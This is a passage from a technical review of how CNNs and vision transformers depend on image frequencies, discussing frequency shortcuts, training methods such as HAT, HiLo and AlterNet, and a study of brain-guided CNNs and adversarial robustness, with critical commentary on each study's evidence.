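However, contrastive training doesn't favour low frequencies in every network. Gavrikov and Keuper's contrastive ResNet-50s kept less of their accuracy on low-pass images than the ordinary ResNet-50 did, and about as much on high-pass images. But Gavrikov and Keuper compared them with a network trained on labels rather than on masked images, and most of the contrastive methods were old. They also measured reliance, while Park and colleagues' noise test measured sensitivity. The effect of a training objective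 may still depend on the architecture, but neither study varied both the objective and the architecture.

The choice of training objective is a serious problem for claims about ViTs as a group. A study that tests only contrastive ViTs could find them insensitive to fine detail, while a study of masked-image ViTs could find much less difference from CNNs. Park and colleagues did not train a matching CNN with each objective, so it is unknown how much changing the objective narrows the usual gap between ViTs and CNNs.

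### Frequency shortcuts for particular classes

The training images also determine which frequencies are useful. Gavrikov and Keuper suspect that some networks recognise high-pass images through frequency shortcuts, which are small sets of frequencies that happen to identify a class in the training data. *What do neural networks learn in image classification?* (Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, 2023) tested for such shortcuts in CNNs and a ViT.

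One experiment used artificial images of 32 by 32 pixels in four classes. One class contained frequencies from a single band, while the others combined several bands. A ResNet-18 generally learned the single-band class first, even when its frequencies came from the highest band. Networks can therefore learn whichever frequencies separate the classes most easily, and don't always learn coarse structure before fine detail.

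The researchers then used ImageNet-10, a set of ten ImageNet classes. Photographs of zebras have unusually strong middle and high frequencies, and photographs of hummingbirds are weak at almost all frequencies. A ResNet-18 learned to pick out both classes early in training. To find the frequencies it depended on, the researchers used four steps:

1. Remove one frequency from all test images of a class and record how much the network's loss rises.
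2. Repeat this for every frequency and keep the 5% that matter most for the class.
3. Filter the test images of all ten classes so that only these frequencies remain.
4. Count how many images of the class the network still recognises, and how many images of other classes it now assigns to it.

A high count in both cases indicates a shortcut, because the retained frequencies lead the network to the same label whatever the picture shows. The table gives examples:

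| Network | Class | Images of the class recognised | Images of other classes given this label |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Zebra | 80% | 12% |
| ResNet-18 | Container ship | 54% | 19% |
| ResNet-50 | Container ship | 70% | 23% |
| VGG-16 | Container ship | 70% | 42% |
| ResNet-18, repainted training images | Siamese cat | 98% | 55% |
| ViT-B | Siamese cat | 82% | 22% |
| ViT-B | Container ship | 92% | 25% |

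Shortcuts varied between classes and changed with training. AutoAugment weakened both of the ResNet-18's shortcuts in the table, while AugMix weakened the one for zebras and strengthened the one for container ships. Training on repainted images created a new shortcut for Siamese cats, apparently based on shape, so a frequency shortcut does not have to depend on texture or fine detail.

The ViT result needs more caution because Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues reused the most important frequencies of the ResNet-18 trained on repainted images instead of searching for the ViT's own. They conclude that the ViT can exploit shortcuts that the ResNet had learned. This holds for Siamese cats, but the ViT recognised 92% of container ships from the same frequencies while that ResNet recognised only 6%, so the ViT's result for ships can't come from a shared shortcut.

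The ViT recognised an average of 46% of the filtered images across all ten classes and the ResNet 25%, even though the frequencies had been chosen for the ResNet. Part of the ViT's success may be due to its tolerance of missing information.

Pinto and colleagues found similar behaviour in a simpler test that included ConvNeXt and Swin. They joined a handwritten digit to a CIFAR-10 photograph, so that either part was enough to choose between two labels. After training, every network's accuracy stayed above 95% when they randomised the photographs, but fell to between 48% and 53%, about chance, when they randomised the digits. Both CNNs and transformers relied on the digit, which was easier to learn, and almost ignored the photograph. This suggests that attention doesn't stop a network from using the simplest cue available, although the test doesn't separate frequencies.

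### Low-frequency shortcuts in texture-driven tasks

ImageNet and CIFAR-10 mostly contain objects with recognisable shapes. In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied tasks in which fine patterns matter more, such as classifying tissue samples, textiles and types of ground. If CNNs are inherently biased towards fine detail, they should easily learn to use it in these tasks.

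The researchers applied the DCT to each whole image and removed coefficients in diagonal strips, from coarse to fine. They measured how much a trained ResNet-50 relied on each strip by removing one strip at a time from the test images. On the texture-driven tasks, most of the loss in accuracy came from a few of the lowest strips. On CIFAR-10, the losses were spread more evenly across the strips.

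Şirin and colleagues also trained new networks on images without the lowest frequencies. This improved accuracy on the texture-driven tasks by up to 10%, compared with 0.6% on CIFAR-10. For the textile images, the best result came from removing 17 strips, which reach up to 8 cycles per image along each axis. The ordinary ResNet-50 had therefore relied on coarse information even though finer information could support better predictions. They attribute this to background features such as shading and camera effects, which are few and easy to learn.

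Corruptions affected the ordinary ResNet-50 as expected for a model that relies on coarse structure. Mild Gaussian blur hardly changed its accuracy on these tasks, but mild fog lowered it by as much as 70%. Removing the lowest frequencies from the images recovered up to 40%. A standard CNN therefore showed the pattern that frequency accounts usually attribute to ViTs.

Şirin and colleagues report similar conclusions for two small ViTs trained on the same tasks, and found that large pretrained networks can also have low-frequency shortcuts. The amount of detail a network uses therefore depends strongly on the task. However, removing a low-frequency strip usually changes an image more than removing a high-frequency one, so part of the uneven loss may reflect the size of the change. The improvement after retraining is harder to explain this way, because the networks did better without the coarse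 information they had been using.

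## Changing which frequencies a network uses

If dependence on fine detail, which high frequencies carry, makes a network fragile, reducing that dependence should make it more robust. Researchers have both increased and reduced networks' use of high frequencies, which tests causation more directly than comparing networks that already differ. However, a method may not change which frequencies the network uses, or it may also change something else, such as how much training the network gets. A method can also improve accuracy on ordinary images without improving it on corrupted or adversarial ones. Most methods for ViTs aim to improve accuracy on ordinary images, and their designers often didn't test robustness.

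### Adversarial training for fine detail

Bai and colleagues, who see ViTs' weak use of fine detail as a handicap, tried to correct it with a method called HAT. It trains a ViT on ordinary images and on adversarially perturbed copies of them. The loss for an image x is

L(x) + max [α · L(x + δ) + β · KL(x + δ, x)], over all δ with no value larger than ε

Here L is the usual classification loss and δ is the perturbation. KL measures how much the network's predicted probabilities differ between the perturbed image and the original. With α at 3 and β at 0.01, the method mainly rewards correct labels on the perturbed images. In the standard setting, training has five steps:

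1. Run the network on a batch of ordinary images and calculate the gradients for both the weights and the pixels.
2. Change each pixel value by 1/255 in the direction that raises the loss, up to a total of 2/255.
3. Run the network on the perturbed images and repeat, for three runs in all, adding up the gradients for the weights.
4. Update the weights once, using the sum.
5. After 200 of the 300 passes through the data, switch to ordinary images only.

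Bai and colleagues first confined the perturbations to one frequency band. The table shows ViT-B's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images:

| Perturbations in training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 82.0% |
| Low frequencies | 81.9% |
| High frequencies | 83.0% |
| All frequencies | 83.2% |

High-frequency perturbations also improved accuracy on high-pass images, as the researchers had hoped. HAT uses perturbations of all frequencies because this is simpler and works slightly better.

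However, the comparison is uneven because the low and high bands differ in size as well as frequency. With the filters as printed, the low band contains 4,807 Fourier coefficients and the high band 81. If the formula is a misprint and the filters were square, the low band contains 121 and the high band 3,951. In either case, one kind of perturbation could combine many more waves than the other.

HAT improved accuracy on both ordinary and corrupted images. A lower mean corruption error (mCE) is better:

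| Network | ImageNet, without HAT | ImageNet, with HAT | mCE, without HAT | mCE, with HAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-T | 72.2% | 73.3% | 70.0 | 66.8 |
| ViT-S | 80.1% | 80.9% | 53.3 | 49.7 |
| ViT-B | 82.0% | 83.2% | 46.4 | 42.2 |
| Swin-T | 81.2% | 82.0% | 58.0 | 53.9 |
| Swin-S | 83.0% | 83.3% | 51.8 | 48.6 |
| Swin-B | 83.5% | 84.0% | 51.7 | 46.9 |

Extra computation doesn't explain the gain in accuracy on ordinary images. HAT takes about 2.3 times as much computation as normal training, but a ViT-B trained on ordinary images with the same amount of computation reached only 82.4%. HAT also raised a ResNet-50 from 79.8% to 80.2%, so its benefit isn't limited to ViTs.

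Fourier heat maps show that HAT made ViT-B less sensitive to noise, especially at the higher frequencies on the maps, which stop at 31 cycles per image along each axis. So the network became both better at using fine detail and less sensitive to disturbances in it, which counts against the idea that using more fine detail makes a network fragile. But HAT also trains the network on perturbed images, which could alone explain the lower corruption error.

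Bai and colleagues do not report accuracy under adversarial attack. Training on perturbations usually improves it, but the last 100 passes of training use only unperturbed images, which could undo part of the improvement.

### Strengthening the differences between tokens

Wang and colleagues designed AttnScale and FeatScale to counter the smoothing described by their theorem, in which repeated attention leaves only the average token. AttnScale splits the attention matrix A into an average and a remainder, then strengthens the remainder:

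A_average = (1/n) · 11ᵀ

A_remainder = A − A_average

A_new = A_average + (1 + ω) · A_remainder

The matrix 11ᵀ contains only ones, so A_average replaces each of the n tokens with their mean. Each head in each layer learns its own ω, which starts at 0 and so initially leaves the attention unchanged.

In the earlier example with attention weights of 0.7 and 0.3, every entry of A_average is 0.5 and the entries of the remainder are 0.2 and −0.2. If ω is 1.5, the new weights are 1 and 0, and the tokens 10 and 12 keep their values. If ω is 4, the weights are 1.5 and −0.5, and the tokens become 9 and 13. Softmax cannot produce a negative weight, so the theorem no longer applies to the modified matrix.

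FeatScale makes a similar correction after attention. It splits each channel of the output into its mean and the differences from the mean, then multiplies the mean by 1 + s and the differences by 1 + t, where s and t are learned. If attention has turned 10 and 12 into 10.6 and 11.4, an s of 0 and a t of 1.5 restore the original values.

The table gives accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images. CaiT is a ViT designed for greater depth:

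| Network | Layers | Original | AttnScale | FeatScale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-S | 12 | 79.8% | 80.7% | 80.9% |
| DeiT-S | 24 | 80.5% | 81.1% | 81.3% |
| CaiT-S | 24 | 82.6% | 83.2% | 83.2% |
| Swin-S | 24 | 83.0% | 83.4% | 83.5% |

The original scores come from Wang and colleagues' own training runs. For the 24-layer DeiT-S, they also list a previously reported accuracy of 81.0%, which would reduce the gains to 0.1 and 0.3 points. DeiT-S also gained more with 12 layers than with 24, although smoothing should do more harm in a deeper network. This is only weak evidence against their explanation, because the two depths used different training settings.

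Both methods kept tokens more distinct in deep layers, but they strengthen coarse differences between tokens as well as fine ones, so the added distinctness doesn't show that the networks used more fine detail from the image. Wang and colleagues ran all their experiments on ordinary ImageNet images, so the methods' effects on robustness to corruption and adversarial attacks are unknown.

### Separate attention heads for coarse and fine patterns

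HiLo attention gives different heads different frequency bands. Pan, Cai and Zhuang introduced it in *Fast Vision Transformers with HiLo Attention* (2022), mainly to save computation. They reason that fine patterns require precise comparisons between neighbours, while coarse patterns require comparisons across the whole image but less precision.

The high-frequency heads compute attention only within windows of 2 by 2 tokens. The low-frequency heads first average the tokens in each window, then let every original token attend to the averages from all windows. The layer joins the two sets of outputs. In the main networks, about 90% of the heads in layers that use this split are low-frequency.

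If a row of tokens has the values 10, 12, 10, 12 and each window is two tokens wide, both window averages are 11. The averages that the low-frequency heads combine therefore no longer contain the alternation. The high-frequency heads still receive 10 and 12, but they can also pass on the average of 11. HiLo thus limits how far these heads can attend but doesn't force them to remove coarse information.

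Pan and colleagues compared the spectra of both outputs on a 14-by-14 grid and found more high frequencies in the output of the local heads. On this grid, high frequencies are again differences between patches, not pixel detail.

The researchers compared HiLo with ordinary attention in their small network, LITv2-S. ADE20K is a set of scenes for segmentation, and its score measures the overlap between predicted and true regions:

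| Attention | ImageNet accuracy | Images per second | ADE20K score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.3% | 1,293 | 43.7% |
| HiLo | 82.0% | 1,471 | 44.3% |

Separating the bands made the network faster but slightly less accurate on ImageNet. A network with only high-frequency heads did badly, but all other splits scored within about 0.2 points of each other. Using only low-frequency heads hardly changed classification accuracy but lowered the segmentation score from 44.3% to 43.7%, which is consistent with segmentation needing more detail. Pan and colleagues did not test HiLo on corrupted images or attacks, so their results don't show whether frequency use affects robustness.

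### Alternating convolution and attention

Park and Kim designed AlterNet to combine the smoothing they had measured in attention with the sharpening they had measured in convolution. They convert a CNN in three steps:

1. Starting from the end of the network, replace every other convolution block with an attention block.
2. If a new attention block doesn't improve performance, replace a convolution block at the end of an earlier stage instead.
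3. Give the attention blocks in later stages more heads and wider layers.

They applied these rules to a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, using attention within local windows. Attention in the last stage raised accuracy considerably, and one attention block at the end of the second stage also helped, but two or more in the third stage lowered accuracy. The finished network did better than the CNNs and ordinary ViTs they compared it with, on both CIFAR-100 and its corrupted version, CIFAR-100-C.

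Small gains in such a search may be due to chance. CIFAR-100 has 10,000 test images, so an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of 0.4 percentage points, and retraining the same network adds further variation. Keeping changes that improve performance, as the design rules require, also favors lucky results. If researchers choose the best of five equally good networks on the same test images, its score will be about 0.5 points too high on average, assuming independent errors. Small differences between versions of AlterNet therefore mean little without repeated training runs and separate images for the final test.

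Even a reliable gain would not show that frequency was the cause. AlterNet also had a flatter loss surface than ResNet early in training, so it may have done better because its weights were easier to optimise. Park and Kim's main experiments with AlterNet did not include attacks or noise in separate frequency bands. Better accuracy on corrupted images may not carry over to adversarial images, since other hybrids had done about as badly as CNNs under high-frequency perturbations.

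### Penalising frequencies in the input gradient

The methods of Krishnamachari and colleagues act on image frequencies directly. During training, they add a penalty to the classification loss:

total loss = classification loss + λ · penalty

They set λ to 0.5. The penalty uses Pₖ, the share of the input gradient's power at k cycles per image. In an image N pixels wide, they define four versions:

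| Where the network should be sensitive | Penalty | Preferred range in a 224-pixel image |
|---|---|---|
| Low frequencies | Sum of Pₖ above N/6 | Up to about 37 cycles |
| Middle frequencies | Sum of Pₖ below N/6 and above N/3 | About 37 to 75 cycles |
| High frequencies | Sum of Pₖ below N/3 | Above about 75 cycles |
| All frequencies | Σ Pₖ log Pₖ, with shares taken up to N/2 | Equal shares up to 112 cycles |

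The last penalty is smallest when every ring of frequencies has the same share. Training with any of the four penalties requires an extra backward pass to compute how changes to the network's weights would alter its input gradient.

Because the penalties depend only on shares of the gradient's power, training can lower them without making the network less sensitive to fine detail. Suppose the gradient has a power of 2 at low frequencies and 8 at high ones, which gives a low-frequency penalty of 0.8. If training raises the low-frequency power to 72 and leaves the high-frequency power at 8, the penalty falls to 0.1 because the network has become much more sensitive to coarse changes.

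The earlier low-pass tests of a middle-frequency and a high-frequency network showed that the penalties changed which frequencies the networks relied on. Krishnamachari and colleagues also report higher accuracy on images whose frequency content differs from that of the training data. This is evidence that the frequencies a network uses can affect its robustness to such changes, but Yin and colleagues' trade-off between noise and fog suggests that the best band to target depends on the change.

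Those gains don't mean the network is robust to adversarial attacks, because an attacker can search the frequencies it is still sensitive to. The regularisation experiments used only CNNs (ResNet-50, EfficientNet-B0, MobileNetV2 and DenseNet), and a penalty that works for CNNs may have different side effects in a ViT.

### Frequency use in brain-guided CNNs

In May 2026, Shao and colleagues published a more direct test of whether relying on lower frequencies makes networks robust to adversarial attacks. They started with CNNs trained with neural guidance, in which a network learns to classify images while one of its last layers also learns to match recordings of human brain activity. Earlier work had shown that guidance makes CNNs more robust to attacks, and some researchers had suggested that it works by shifting them towards low frequencies.

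The study trained seven guided networks, each with recordings from a different region of the ventral visual stream, the chain of brain areas involved in recognising objects. Guidance from later regions produced more robust networks. Guidance from random noise, or from recordings for different images, did not produce these gains.

Shao and colleagues took the spectra of successful PGD perturbations, with a radius of 4/255, and compared each band's share of the energy with its share for a network trained without guidance. Across the seven guided networks and three controls, several changes in these shares went with changes in robustness:

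| Band (cycles per image) | Rank correlation between a larger share and greater robustness |
|---|---|
| Below 3.5 | 0.87 |
| 7 to 14 | −0.67 |
| 28 to 56 | 0.98 |
| 56 to 112 | −0.81 |

The most robust networks were therefore relatively more sensitive to the lowest frequencies and less sensitive to the highest. The strongest correlation was in the band from 28 to 56 cycles, which Subramanian and colleagues had found critical for human recognition. Shao and colleagues call this band the human channel.

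These correlations are less independent than they look, because the shares in all bands add up to 100%. The correlations also cannot show whether the frequency shift caused the robustness or guidance caused both.

### Separating frequency from robustness

To separate these possibilities, Shao and colleagues changed frequency use without any brain recordings. They trained ResNet-18s from scratch on 50 ImageNet classes and altered either 30% or 50% of the training images. In each altered image, they kept the phases in a chosen band and randomised the others:

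φ′ = angle of [M · e^(iφ) + (1 − M) · e^(iφ_random)]

φ is the original phase of a wave. M is 1 where the original phase should remain and 0 where a random one should replace it, and values in between blend the two. The magnitudes stay the same. Outside the chosen band, the image keeps its usual energy but loses the arrangement of edges and other patterns, so the network has a reason to ignore these frequencies.

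Shao and colleagues also tried ordinary filtering, which removes the other frequencies instead of scrambling them. Filtering gave less precise control over which frequencies the network used and did not improve robustness. They suggest that filtering does not train the network to rely less on the removed frequencies when they reappear in ordinary images.

They tested the networks on unaltered images and under PGD attacks with radii from 1/255 to 7/255, training each version five times. Two of the low-frequency versions used masks shaped like Gaussian blur, which also keep part of the human channel:

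| Phases kept in the altered training images | Robustness compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|
| 28 to 56 cycles (human channel) | Lower, especially with more altered images |
| Below 3.5 cycles | Similar or slightly higher |
| Low frequencies, one blur width | Similar or slightly higher |
| Low frequencies, several blur widths | Similar or slightly higher |
| Below 3.5 cycles in some images, 28 to 56 in others | Lower |

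The spectra of the perturbations confirmed that training had shifted the networks' sensitivity towards the intended bands. The last version in the table increased both shares that had risen in the most robust guided networks, but it was less robust than an ordinary network, so matching part of a robust network's frequency pattern did not make it robust.

The gains from low-frequency training were small, and the study describes them inconsistently. Its results report slight improvements, but a sentence in its methods describes all the frequency-biased networks as no more robust than the ordinary one.

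For a closer comparison with the guided networks, the researchers trained another set of low-frequency networks with a matching recipe. The version that kept only frequencies below 3.5 cycles shifted about twice as far towards low frequencies as the guided networks but was no more robust than any of them. The version with several blur widths shifted up to four times as far and was as robust as the network guided by the lateral occipital region (LO), which barely shifted. Low-frequency training can therefore improve robustness, but guidance achieved the same gain with much less change in frequency use, so something else must account for most of its benefit.

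Shao and colleagues also scrambled one band at a time and kept the rest. Scrambling the human channel lowered robustness, but scrambling frequencies below 3.5 cycles lowered it more. Coarse structure therefore seems to matter for robustness, even though emphasising it brings little extra benefit. Because a network can compensate for a scrambled band by using others, this experiment doesn't measure exactly how much each band contributes.

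The low-frequency networks did not become much more brain-like either. Shao and colleagues measured whether pairs of images that produced similar brain activity also produced similar features in a network. Low-frequency training raised this agreement slightly at most, and far less than guidance did in two of the three brain regions. They conclude that the frequency shift is mostly a by-product of learning more human-like features. They suggest that guidance may work by grouping images of the same class more tightly and separating the classes more clearly, but they didn't test this.

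Their results apply most directly to changes made through training images. Shao and colleagues cite work by Li and colleagues in which a fixed low-pass filter at the front of a CNN improved adversarial robustness. But such a filter also changes the gradients that an attack follows, so the network may look more robust partly because the attack works less well.

The robustness score summarises accuracy under attack, so a network that became worse at recognising ordinary images would score lower even if perturbations did no extra damage. Part of the measured harm from emphasising the human channel may therefore be a loss of ordinary accuracy. The study also did not test common corruptions. A shift towards low frequencies could still help against pixel noise, even if it gives little protection from attacks. It did help against noise in Yin and colleagues' experiments, but not in Lu's with weight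 decay.

### Whether the result applies to ViTs

The study showed that a shift towards low frequencies was not enough to reproduce the robustness of guided CNNs. It included no ViTs, so frequency use may still matter for their robustness. But the claim that ViTs withstand attacks because they prefer low frequencies needs its own evidence, even if the preference is real.

The same training could also affect a ViT differently. With 16-pixel patches, frequencies below 3.5 cycles per image appear as differences between tokens, while the human channel lies mostly inside individual patches, so scrambling those low frequencies would disturb different parts of the network's processing than scrambling the human channel. The division is less abrupt in a CNN that starts with small filters and shrinks its grid gradually. ViTs may also have less to gain from a shift towards low frequencies, because several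 studies found that they are already more vulnerable than CNNs at low frequencies.

A direct test would be to train the same ViT with different frequency bands scrambled, use both filtering and noise to confirm that the frequencies it relies on have changed, and then measure its accuracy on ordinary, corrupted and adversarial images. Among the methods for ViTs, HAT comes closest, since it was tested for both frequency use and accuracy on corrupted images. But HAT uses adversarial training, while phase scrambling could change frequency use without it.
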